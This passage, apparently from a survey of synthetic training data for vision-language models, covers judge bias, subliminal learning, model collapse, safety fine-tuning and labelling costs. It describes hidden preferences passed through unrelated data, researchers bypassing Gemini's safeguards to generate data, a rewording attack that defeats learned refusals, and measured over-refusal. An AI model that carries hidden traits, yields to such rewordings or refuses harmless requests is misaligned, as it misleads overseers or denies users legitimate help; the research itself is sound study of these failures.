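A student contributes 20% to the bias score if it wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is. With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, roughly equivalent to win rates of 62% and 38%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with a larger student model, Qwen2.5-14B, followed the same pattern. So using one model as both teacher and judge doesn't always cause a measurable bias, and the 23.6% figure doesn't apply to every pair.

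Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

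The second row is a concern for open projects because a developer may choose a judge from one company and a teacher from another without knowing that the teacher was trained on the judge's output.

A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source. The judges generally couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, but the answers did contain recognisable traces of the teacher. A small text classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when only the format was neutralised.

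The leakage score shows that judges disagree but not which one is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how often GPT-4 chose its student's answer when people preferred the other, then subtracted the rate of the opposite error. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in favour of GPT-4's own students.

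Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems. For multimodal models, this suggests that open-ended descriptions are more at risk than counts or chart values. ALLaVA's strong result on a test graded by its own teacher, GPT-4V, fits this pattern but doesn't establish it. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same VLM, each on descriptions from a different, unrelated teacher, and have both teachers judge both students.

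The training method also affects leakage. When the small models learned by DPO from the teachers' judgements instead of imitating their answers, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. DPO probably transfers less of the judge's style because the student learns from its own answers, but the judge can still pass on its mistakes.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the student with an unrelated judge, or with known answers where possible. Changing the prompt is much less effective. In the human-labelled test, the difference rose slightly from 17.8 points to 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce bias, and fell only to 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first. Paraphrasing the answers gave 18.7, although neutralising style had helped in the other experiment. Estimating the judge's bias on separate examples and correcting for it reduced the difference to 7.3 points, the only large improvement.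 That correction needs suitable examples, so it may work less well on new kinds of request.

### Preferences carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

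1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A program removes any output that contains anything else.
4. A fresh copy of the same base model trains on the numbers, without the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask this student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. A developer reading the training data would have no reason to expect this, because the data contains only numbers.

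Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The rate fell to 1.0% with a much lower rank, and to 12.9% when the team removed the developers' default prompt at test time. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's parameters, so they call it an artifact of LoRA.

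Other experiments contradict that last conclusion and show that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, although the settings still matter a great deal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all of its parameters. Training for longer could strengthen the preference but also damaged the model's general language ability.

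Tang and colleagues also tested the usual condition that teacher and student must share a base model. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design and data, different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
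| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model isn't necessary, but without one the effect is usually small or absent. The team also found that the frequency of each number in the teacher's sequences explains part of the transfer. When they replaced the sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order, the Pythia models retained 40–92% of the effect. The OLMo models retained only 5–36%, so the frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

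### Subliminal learning with images

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) adapted the experiment to VLMs in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*. They trained one copy of a model to choose pictures of a particular animal and another to choose that animal only half the time. They then gave both copies images of one to eight coloured shapes. For each image, the copies produced eight numbers from a range that depended on how many shapes it contained. With four shapes, for example, every number had to be between 25 and 49.

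The team kept only images for which both teachers followed the rules. It then trained two students, both fresh copies of the original VLM, on the same 8,000 images, using a different teacher's numbers for each. In the test, each student chose one of six animal pictures.

A 3-billion-parameter student of the teacher that favored pandas chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. This 9.9-point difference was the largest across four models, six animals and two ways of generating the numbers. When the same teacher sampled its numbers more randomly, the difference was only 1.6 points. Preferences for features of faces, such as hats or beards, transferred by 1.3 to 3.5 points, and some of those differences could be due to chance.

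Hatami and colleagues explain why sharing a base model matters by treating each model's parameters as a point in space. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, $\theta_T$ the biased teacher and $\delta$ the change in the student during training. The change in the squared distance between student and teacher is

$$\|\theta_0+\delta-\theta_T\|^2-\|\theta_0-\theta_T\|^2=\|\delta\|^2-2\,\delta^\top(\theta_T-\theta_0)$$

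If $\delta$ is small, the last term matters more, so the student moves closer to the teacher whenever its change points even partly toward the teacher. Suppose the models have just two parameters, with the student starting at (0, 0) and the teacher at (1, 0). If training on numbers moves the student to (0.2, 0.3), the squared distance between them falls from 1 to 0.73, although most of the movement was sideways. Because the same parameters also affect the choice of animal, the student may now choose pandas more often. In a student with a different base model, the corresponding parameters do something else.

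This argument shows how transfer can happen, but not that it must. In the panda experiment, the difference grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000. In some other settings, more data didn't strengthen the effect. All of these experiments used LoRA, so they don't show whether the result would hold when all of a VLM's parameters are trained.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that training on text alone can affect generated images. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers from teachers told to love a particular animal, colour or style. They then used these students to process prompts in an image generator, leaving the rest of the generator unchanged.

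The prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often with the student of a teacher that had a preference for cats than with the original model. Students of teachers with preferences for owls and leopards had similar effects on suitable prompts. But preferred colours and art styles appeared less than one point more often, even though the students' internal representations of images had shifted towards them.

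The students also learned the topic more reliably than the teacher's attitude. When the teacher was told to hate cats, its students still led to more pictures of cats, including for prompts about a loved animal. "Preference" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what the students acquired, since in this experiment they mostly became more likely to bring up cats.

### Preferences carried by a judge's scores

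A judge model can also pass on a preference without writing any training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student language models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored the lists for GRPO training. The judge was usually a copy of the student with an added preference for one animal. Each score measured how likely the judge was to generate the list.

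Kim and Choi compared students whose judges preferred different animals. Of 48 settings, 17 showed clear transfer towards the judge's animal. When the judges scored invented words, they tended to favour those that shared letters with the animal's name, so the training data wasn't entirely unrelated to the animal. When they scored numbers, their preferences affected the size of the numbers they scored highly.

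The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by around 7%, and in several settings the students' actual answers barely changed. The researchers didn't detect transfer when the judge came from another model family. They tested only text, but the result matters for VLM developers who use a specially tuned copy of the student as its judge.

Filtering for suspicious words can't prevent any of this, so the most practical precaution is to use a teacher or judge with a different base model. The Pythia and OLMo results suggest that this greatly reduces transfer but doesn't rule it out. Developers can also exclude the tokens that carry most of the signal from training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites earlier text-only work in which transfer weakened when training left out the positions where differently biased teachers choose different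 tokens. In its own data, five tokens accounted for around 70% of the measured difference in each sequence. Finding those tokens is much easier if the developer already suspects a particular bias.

Amjith and colleagues offer a way to look for an unknown preference in a student model. Their "weight lens" finds words that the changes in a student's parameters make more likely. It identified the topic of the preference for nearly every student they tested, including colours that didn't appear more often in the generated images. This is promising, but their students had learned from data with one deliberately added trait. A normal training run changes many things at once, so an unwanted preference may be harder to pick out.

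### Rare cases that disappear over generations

When each model learns from the previous model's output, the data can become less varied until some of the original content is lost. This problem is called model collapse, and chance alone can start it.

Suppose one in 100 training pictures shows a unicycle. A generator trained on them produces 100 new pictures, which become the only training data for the next generator. Even if the first generator has learned the right proportion, the chance that none of its 100 pictures shows a unicycle is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next generator has no unicycles to learn from and the category is lost. The chance of loss rises to about 53% after two generations and 73% after five.

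Larger datasets make such accidents much less likely, but they don't help if the generator consistently overproduces common subjects. Suppose each generator produces unicycles 20% less often than they appeared in its training data. Their share of the pictures falls from 1% to 0.8%, then to 0.64%, and keeps shrinking however many pictures each generator makes.

Keeping real pictures changes the outcome. This table shows the share of unicycles in the training data after ten generations, under the same assumption:

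| Contents of each new training set | Share of unicycles |
|---|---|
| Only the newest generated pictures | 0.11% |
| 10% original pictures, 90% newest generated ones | 0.38% |
| Half original pictures, half newest generated ones | 0.83% |
| All original pictures and every generated set so far | 0.66% |

If every set contains a fixed proportion of original pictures, the share stops falling. When half of each set is original, the share settles at 0.83%, the solution to $p = 0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.8p$. If developers keep everything, the share continues to fall, but slowly, because the original pictures make up less and less of the total.

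Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models got worse over successive generations when newly generated data replaced the old data, but that this largely stopped when the generated data was added to the original real data. The result held for language models and for models that generate images and molecules. It is strong evidence against the claim that training on synthetic data inevitably ruins models, because few developers would deliberately throw away all their real data.

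In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) studied training loops that include both VLMs and diffusion models. They found that collapse can look different in these loops. The match between images and text may improve during collapse, so a developer who tracks only that match could miss a loss of variety. Using more varied models and relabelling data with a model that doesn't change between generations reduced the problem.

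Most VLM projects that rely on generated text still use real photographs, so they are not close to a closed loop. Their more immediate risk is a narrow range of questions and descriptions. Developers can sample subjects evenly, as the AMALIA-VL team did, and count rare subjects before and after filtering. The count matters because a filter that removes difficult or unusual examples can reduce variety even in a single generation.

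## Safety behaviour trained from generated data

A VLM usually starts from a language model that has already learned to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime. Adding images can weaken those refusals in two ways. Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's parameters using examples that nearly all reward answering rather than refusing. The language model also learned its refusals from text, before it received vectors from an image encoder, so it may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in a picture.

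### What visual instruction tuning does to refusals

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured the first effect by giving the same text, without any image, to several VLMs and to the language models behind them. They used harmful instructions from AdvBench, a text-only test, both alone and with an added line pressing the model to agree. They also used XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered:

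| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench, with pressure | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (language model) | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on Vicuna | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| The same, with cleaned training data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (language model) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

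LLaVA-1.5 answered almost three times as many of the unsafe XSTest questions as Vicuna. It also answered more of the safe ones, which is an improvement, so the tuning seems to have made it more likely to answer questions of both kinds. A program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers to unsafe questions may have been harmless.

Harmful training examples were part of the cause. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data, roughly 0.04% of the total, including sexual material and attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. Removing them undid only about a quarter of the increase on the unsafe XSTest questions. The rest came from harmless examples that also weaken refusals, from harmful examples the classifier missed, or probably from both.

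The second effect is larger. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless pictures and 90.4% of harmful instructions that appeared as text inside an image. Safety training on text alone cut the AdvBench figure under pressure from 78.3% to 8.9%, but it barely changed the two image rates, which fell to 85.1% and 87.0%.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on harmful requests with and without their images. On the public MM-SafetyBench test, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.2% without the images to 12.1% with them. On the paper's own dataset, it rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's share on that dataset rose from 34.9% to 56.5%. Some of these requests mean little without the image, so the increase doesn't come only from weaker refusals.

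Some multimodal models largely avoid this weakness. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of 265 questions, compared with 44.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. All of these models are about two years old or older, so their scores are weak evidence of how safe the best current models are.

### Generating harmful requests and safer answers

As a remedy, Zong and colleagues created VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 request-answer pairs for 2,000 images. GPT-4V first decided whether each image was harmful. For each harmful image, GPT-4V wrote one request and an answer explaining the problem. For each harmless image, it wrote a safe request with a helpful answer and an unsafe request with a refusal.

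After tuning on this data and 5,000 of its ordinary training examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless pictures, down from 87.5%. The ordinary examples were needed to limit over-refusal. With VLGuard alone, the model answered 41.6% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 91.2%, but with the extra examples it answered 80.8%. Outcome-only rewards also caused over-refusal in reinforcement learning.

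VLGuard teaches by imitation, while SPA-VL contains preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They searched a public collection of web images, using six keywords for each of 53 kinds of harm.
2. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote an easy question about each image. Gemini 1.0 Pro turned this into a harder question and a provocative statement. Gemini normally declines such work, so the team used prompts designed to get around its safeguards.
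3. The team collected answers from 12 models, counting as one of them a version of Gemini with its safeguards bypassed, which supplied bad answers.
4. A classifier called MD-Judge labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The team sorted the models into five groups by how often they were safe, then picked two answers to each question from different groups.
5. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team kept only consistent verdicts. When GPT-4V declined to judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision chose instead.

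Zhang and colleagues call this process fully automated, although they inspected all the images by hand to remove inappropriate ones. It produced 93,258 training pairs. The team's classifier, MD-Judge, rated 42.2% of the rejected answers unsafe, but also 11.7% of the chosen ones. Training therefore favours an answer flagged as unsafe in roughly 10,900 pairs, perhaps because the other answer was worse. The chosen answers are also about a fifth longer on average, which gives the student model a cue unrelated to safety.

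### How well the training works

After DPO on about 30,000 preference pairs from SPA-VL, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave no unsafe replies to 265 test questions from the same project. On MM-SafetyBench, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 20.5% to 0.6%. With 90,000 pairs, that rate was slightly higher, at 1.5%, but a helpfulness score rose from 45.7 to 50.6.

The size of such improvements depends heavily on the test settings. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, before safety training, complied with 98.1% of plain AdvBench instructions, while Zong and colleagues found 6.5%. A difference this large on the same benchmark must come mostly from how each team prompted the model or counted its answers, so comparisons within one paper are more trustworthy than those between papers.

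One such comparison shows that the student needs examples of both good and bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 10,000 pairs at a time, changing only which models had written the answers. These are the rates of compliance on AdvBench with pressure:

| Source of the answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| The three safest models | 65.4% |
| The five least safe models | 60.8% |
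| Five relatively safe models | 35.0% |
| All 12 | 6.5% |

For hallucination, pairs from a dozen unrelated models worked less well than pairs from the student itself. Variety may be more useful for safety because a refusal differs obviously from a harmful answer, whatever the writer's style, while an invented object, such as a bench, is a small detail that differences in style can easily hide.

### How often people agree with the judge

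People agreed with GPT-4V on 94–98% of a sample of SPA-VL's pairs, depending on the type of question. Li and colleagues found much lower agreement on VLFeedback's red-teaming subset, which consists of requests meant to provoke unsafe answers. GPT-4V agreed with people on 71% of 200 pairs, and people agreed with each other on 69%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few pairs.

The choice of pairs probably explains most of this gap. SPA-VL pairs answers from models with different safety records and discards the pairs on which GPT-4V contradicted itself. The requests in VLFeedback's subset concern politics, race, reading CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated programs) and attempts to bypass safeguards. Judging whether an answer about politics is biased is much harder than judging whether a model should explain how to commit fraud.

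VLFeedback's averaged scores can also favour harmful answers. Suppose a harmful but accurate answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 1 for ethics, while a refusal scores 1, 5 and 5. Both average 3.67, so the team discards the pair as a tie. If the refusal scores any lower, the harmful answer becomes the preferred one. Li and colleagues still report that DPO on the subset made Qwen-VL-Chat more resistant to harmful requests without weakening its perception.

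### Scoring safety and helpfulness separately

Ji and colleagues avoid averaging by collecting two preferences for each pair of answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. GPT-4o probably made these comparisons, although the method's name refers to human feedback. The paper doesn't state outright who made them, but it justifies the procedure by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators. Human experts rated how harmful the images were.

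The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness preferences and a cost model on the safety ones, where a positive cost means a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning then looks for the most helpful answers whose cost is no higher than zero:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ is the student's average reward, $J_C$ is its average cost and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. The program raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the student is safe enough. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Each answer's total is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 lowers the harmful answer's total from 3 to 1 and raises the safe answer's from 1 to 3, so the safe answer then scores higher.

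The team had to cap $\lambda$ because the model could collapse during training without a limit. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance also worked badly, since the results depended heavily on the chosen value and extreme values produced gibberish.

On the team's own test, GPT-4o preferred the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to the original in 57.9% of comparisons for safety and 77.0% for helpfulness. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone lowered the safety win rate to 23.5%, which is a good reason to track safety separately. Reinforcement learning on the safety labels alone raised it to 95.7%, so the combined method gives up a lot of safety to balance the two goals. If GPT-4o also supplied the training labels, these win rates may overstate the gains of all the models trained on those labels.

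Safety was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of the helpfulness preferences correctly, while the cost model predicted only 54.5% of the safety preferences correctly. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

### Refusals that depend on a word

The main criticism of this kind of training is that a student model can learn when to refuse from superficial features of the request. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of the requests in VLGuard. One common word opened more than 80% of the safe requests, and another appeared only in unsafe ones. GPT-4V wrote all the requests from a single general prompt, so repeated openings are not surprising. A student can lower its training loss by linking those words to answering or refusing, without assessing the request or the picture.

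To test this, Chen and colleagues reworded harmful requests so that they began with the word associated with safe ones. The VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused almost all the original requests, but it answered 29% after one rewording. With three or more attempts per request, over half succeeded, and with many attempts the rate approached 90%. Some increase is expected from repetition alone, since three independent attempts with a 29% chance each would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But rewording without the special word remained ineffective, so the word itself was responsible.

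The same shortcut causes over-refusal. The model often refused harmless requests that began with the word associated with unsafe ones. This makes the strong scores on VLGuard's own test less convincing, because GPT-4V wrote the test requests with the same prompt as the training requests, so they probably share the same openings.

SPA-VL has a related weakness. Ji and colleagues found that adding its images raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe replies by only 6.8 points, compared with 24.0 points for the images in their own dataset. If the text already shows that a request is harmful, the student can learn to refuse without using the image, just as reward models learned to score answers without it.

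Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They tested two methods. Negative preference optimization resembles DPO with only the rejected answer, so it makes harmful replies less likely without supplying a preferred one. Representation misdirection changes the model's internal representations of harmful material. Both methods add a loss on ordinary data that protects the model's general abilities.

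Because the training contains no refusals, it can't directly teach the student to link a word to a refusal. Chen and colleagues report that, in the best cases, unlearning reduced successful attacks by 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84.20%. However, the harmful requests keep their telltale opening words during unlearning, so the student could still learn to suppress its answers whenever one of those words appears. Varying the openings in the training data would be sensible, though it would only remove the cue that researchers have already found.

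### Whose standards the judge applies

An AI judge's harm labels depend partly on its own training and partly on the categories and instructions that a dataset's developers give it. SPA-VL's detailed categories draw on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and VLGuard's draw on guidance from OpenAI and Meta. These documents set out what American companies allow people to do with their products. They are a reasonable starting point for fraud or violence, but a company may also restrict a subject because of legal or commercial risk, and a student model trained on the labels can't distinguish those restrictions from ones meant to prevent harm.

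Developers also disagree about what counts as a safe reply. Zong and colleagues count a refusal as a success. Ji and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to score replies from −3 to 3, giving a plain refusal 0 and reserving the top scores for replies that explain the danger and offer guidance. In one of their examples, someone asks how to manipulate colleagues without being noticed. The original model simply refused, while the trained one called manipulation unethical and suggested better ways to influence people. The judge rated the second reply as safer. That reply is more useful, but the refusal was also harmless, so the rating reflects a preference for moral advice.

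The problem remains when people make the judgements. Human experts rated Ji and colleagues' images on a severity scale that lists skateboarding in a public park as minor dangerous behaviour and a drink at a social gathering as a minor reference to alcohol abuse. An image of political figures can count as moderately sensitive. Many people would see no harm in any of these, and attitudes to alcohol and political criticism differ widely between cultures.

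Overall agreement rates can hide differences between countries. Suppose 70% of annotators in one country prefer answer A about a political cartoon, and 70% in another prefer answer B. A judge that always picks A would agree with people 70% of the time in the first country and 30% in the second. VLFeedback's check used six volunteers who knew the annotation guidelines, so it shows that GPT-4V applied those guidelines about as consistently as they did, but not that people elsewhere would accept its judgments.

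Safety labels may also be less reliable in some languages. The reward models that the AMALIA-VL team tried were unreliable in Portuguese, and a judge that unreliable in a language could easily misread an insult or a euphemism. Developers should therefore check the judge's safety labels with people who speak the language and live where the model will be used.

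## What synthetic data costs, and where human labels still pay

In the published comparisons, a label from a model costs roughly 40 to 130 times less than one from a person. The saving is real, but the prices cover different things and leave out much of the work. A low price also doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time it compares a certain kind of pair.

### What the published prices count

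Li and colleagues put the cost of a VLFeedback sample at $0.004 and that of a human label for LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50, or 125 times as much. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the ratio as about 45 without showing how they got it. Sun and colleagues report paying $3,000 for LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human labels, or $0.30 each, which would make the ratio 75.

The samples aren't equivalent either. A VLFeedback sample is one instruction with four answers, each scored on three scales, while a LLaVA-RLHF sample is one comparison of two replies. At $0.004 each, scoring all 82,400 VLFeedback instructions would have cost about $330, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 399,400 usable pairs the scores produced. Per pair, the human labels were several hundred times as expensive, although a student model learns less from six pairs built from the same four answers than from six unrelated pairs.

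More recent prices are mostly for simpler tasks or for text. *ACT as Human* (2025) gives the cost of sorting 50,000 small images into ten categories. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 at labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. It puts the cost gap at about tenfold, which fits the total bills of $416 for crowdworkers and $28 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 labelled five times as many comments, and the gap in cost per label is 77-fold.

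For preference pairs, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of $1.30 per human sample and one or two cents per synthetic one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports paying between $0.10 and $0.70 per human comparison. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier figure of $10–30 for an expert comparison that takes 5 to 10 minutes.

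| Task | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers about images | $0.30–0.50 per pair | $0.004 per four answers |
| Sorting images into ten categories | $0.08 | $0.002 |
| Labelling comments for hate speech | $0.083 | $0.0011 |
| Comparing text replies for helpfulness | $0.10–1.30 | $0.0102 |
| Comparing summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 |
| Comparing specialist answers | $10–30 | – |

Human labels vary in price far more than machine labels, mainly because the work varies more. A crowdworker can classify a comment in under 20 seconds, but a specialist may need ten minutes to compare two long arguments about a medical scan. So human labels are most expensive in the fields where a general-purpose judge model is also most likely to be wrong.

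Methods that use only models differ much less in cost. Wang and colleagues report that, on the one dataset they measured, making a preference pair takes 571.2 tokens with their DropoutNTP method and 992.7 with RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim method. Banerjee and colleagues used a mid-2026 rate of $0.59 per million output tokens for a 32-billion-parameter text model. At that rate, three million pairs would cost about $1,000 with the first method and $1,760 with the second, ignoring the cost of reading images and prompts. A developer should probably choose between them by the quality of the pairs.

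### What the prices leave out

Some of the largest costs come from checking the data. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 generating their helpfulness conversations but $1,052.67 judging them, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair of replies, shuffling their order. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label for a thirty-second of the judging cost.

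An independent checker can also cost more than the labels. In *ACT as Human*, having people classify all the images would cost $4,000. The total falls to $600 if GPT-4o labels the images and criticises its own labels, and people correct a tenth of them. Using Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, as the critic instead raises the total to $2,500, presumably because the model, though free to download, has to run on rented processors.

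Discarding samples raises the cost of each one kept. The AMALIA-VL team generated 4.8 million question-answer pairs and used 543,000, or nearly nine generated for each one used. Human-labelled datasets also lose samples this way. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students each labelled every item. The team then discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and another 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725. If the second percentage applies to what remained after the first, the project needed about 4.6 labels for each item it kept, including the labels on discarded items.

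Training costs money too. One training run on VLFeedback took Li and colleagues up to 20 hours on 16 A100 processors. Even at an assumed $1 per processor-hour, that is about $320, roughly as much as all the labels. Their price for the labels also excludes the volunteers who checked GPT-4V's judgements, and covers GPT-4V's training only through the developer's per-token charge. Some prices for human labels are also incomplete. The $1.30 estimate covers only the annotators' pay, while the hate-speech figure includes the crowdwork platform's fee, about a quarter of the total.

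Human labeling is also slow. The Skywork team's annotators, fewer than 20 people, produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. A model can label that many pairs in an afternoon, so for a developer who has to relabel data after every training round, the time saved may matter more than the money.

Licences can restrict a synthetic dataset even if every model used to generate it is openly available. Banerjee and colleagues used only such models, but they based their prompts on a collection of personas licensed for non-commercial use, so they plan to release their synthetic data under the same restriction. One of their human datasets, taken from Reddit, has no formal licence. Developers who use a commercial teacher model also have to check whether the provider's current terms allow training a competing model on the teacher's output.

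### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

Most comparisons use the same number of human and AI labels, which leaves out the main advantage of AI labels, their lower price. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared the two at equal budgets. They trained three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the chosen answers and then with DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. An open 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations and replies, and a larger one judged them. A third model then compared each trained model's replies with reference answers.

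Synthetic data clearly outperformed human data at small budgets. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, while $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 human examples. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook the synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, it never overtook the synthetic data, and Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic summaries, compared with 59% with $13,000 of human data.

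Training on only a few human examples could make a model worse. Qwen2.5-7B won 41% of summary comparisons before training but only 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Too much synthetic data could also hurt. When the budget rose from $400 to $1,000, Olmo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and more of its replies broke off mid-sentence.

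These results are useful for anyone with a small budget, but they depend heavily on the price of human labels. The $1.30 estimate comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, which is probably more work than comparing two answers. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. But at Skywork's lowest price of $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, instead of $13,000. Synthetic data would still be better for the first few hundred dollars, but human data would catch up much sooner on helpfulness.

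The experiment also compares whole datasets, so it can't isolate the effect of label quality. The human summarization data dates from 2020, and a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Since training began by imitating the chosen answers, some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from better-written answers. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in earlier claims about AI feedback.

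The human data also varied in quality. One dataset used Reddit votes as a measure of preference, but votes also depend on humor and how early a comment is seen, and training on it made all three models worse. Developers who pay for human labels should find out what the labelers were asked to do.

### What human datasets have done for image models

There is no equally careful budget comparison for VLMs, but some human datasets give an idea of what people's labels add. LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons put hallucination first. Li and colleagues tested the released models before and after training on them:

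| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| MME perception | 1315.7 | 1203.3 |
| MME cognition | 260.0 | 273.2 |
| MM-Vet | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| MathVista | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| MMMU | 33.1 | 30.6 |

The model improved at what the annotators had concentrated on and got worse on most of the other tests. RLHF-V's human corrections, about 1,400 of them, had a similarly narrow effect in Li and colleagues' comparison with VLFeedback. A correction marks the exact words that are wrong, so it contains more information than a choice between two answers. For a specific fault like hallucination, a few thousand dollars of such corrections may well be a better use of money than another 100,000 machine scores.

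A large set of human comparisons doesn't guarantee a good reward model. MM-RLHF, released in 2025, has 120,000 of them, which would cost $60,000 at 50 cents each. Yet its reward model did no better than chance on VL-RewardBench, well behind IXC-2.5-Reward, a model of the same size. IXC-2.5-Reward was trained on preferences from closed models, according to *DT2IT-MRM*, which criticises such labels because the labelling model has no verified reference answer. The two reward models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a direct test of human against AI labels.

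### Errors that more labels can't fix

Human annotators make plenty of mistakes, but if those mistakes are random, more labels will reduce them. Suppose each person picks the wrong answer in 25% of pairs, independently of everyone else. Now take an AI judge that is always right except on one type of pair, such as questions about small objects in the background. That type makes up 10% of the data, and the judge always gets it wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels after a majority vote:

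| Votes per pair | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

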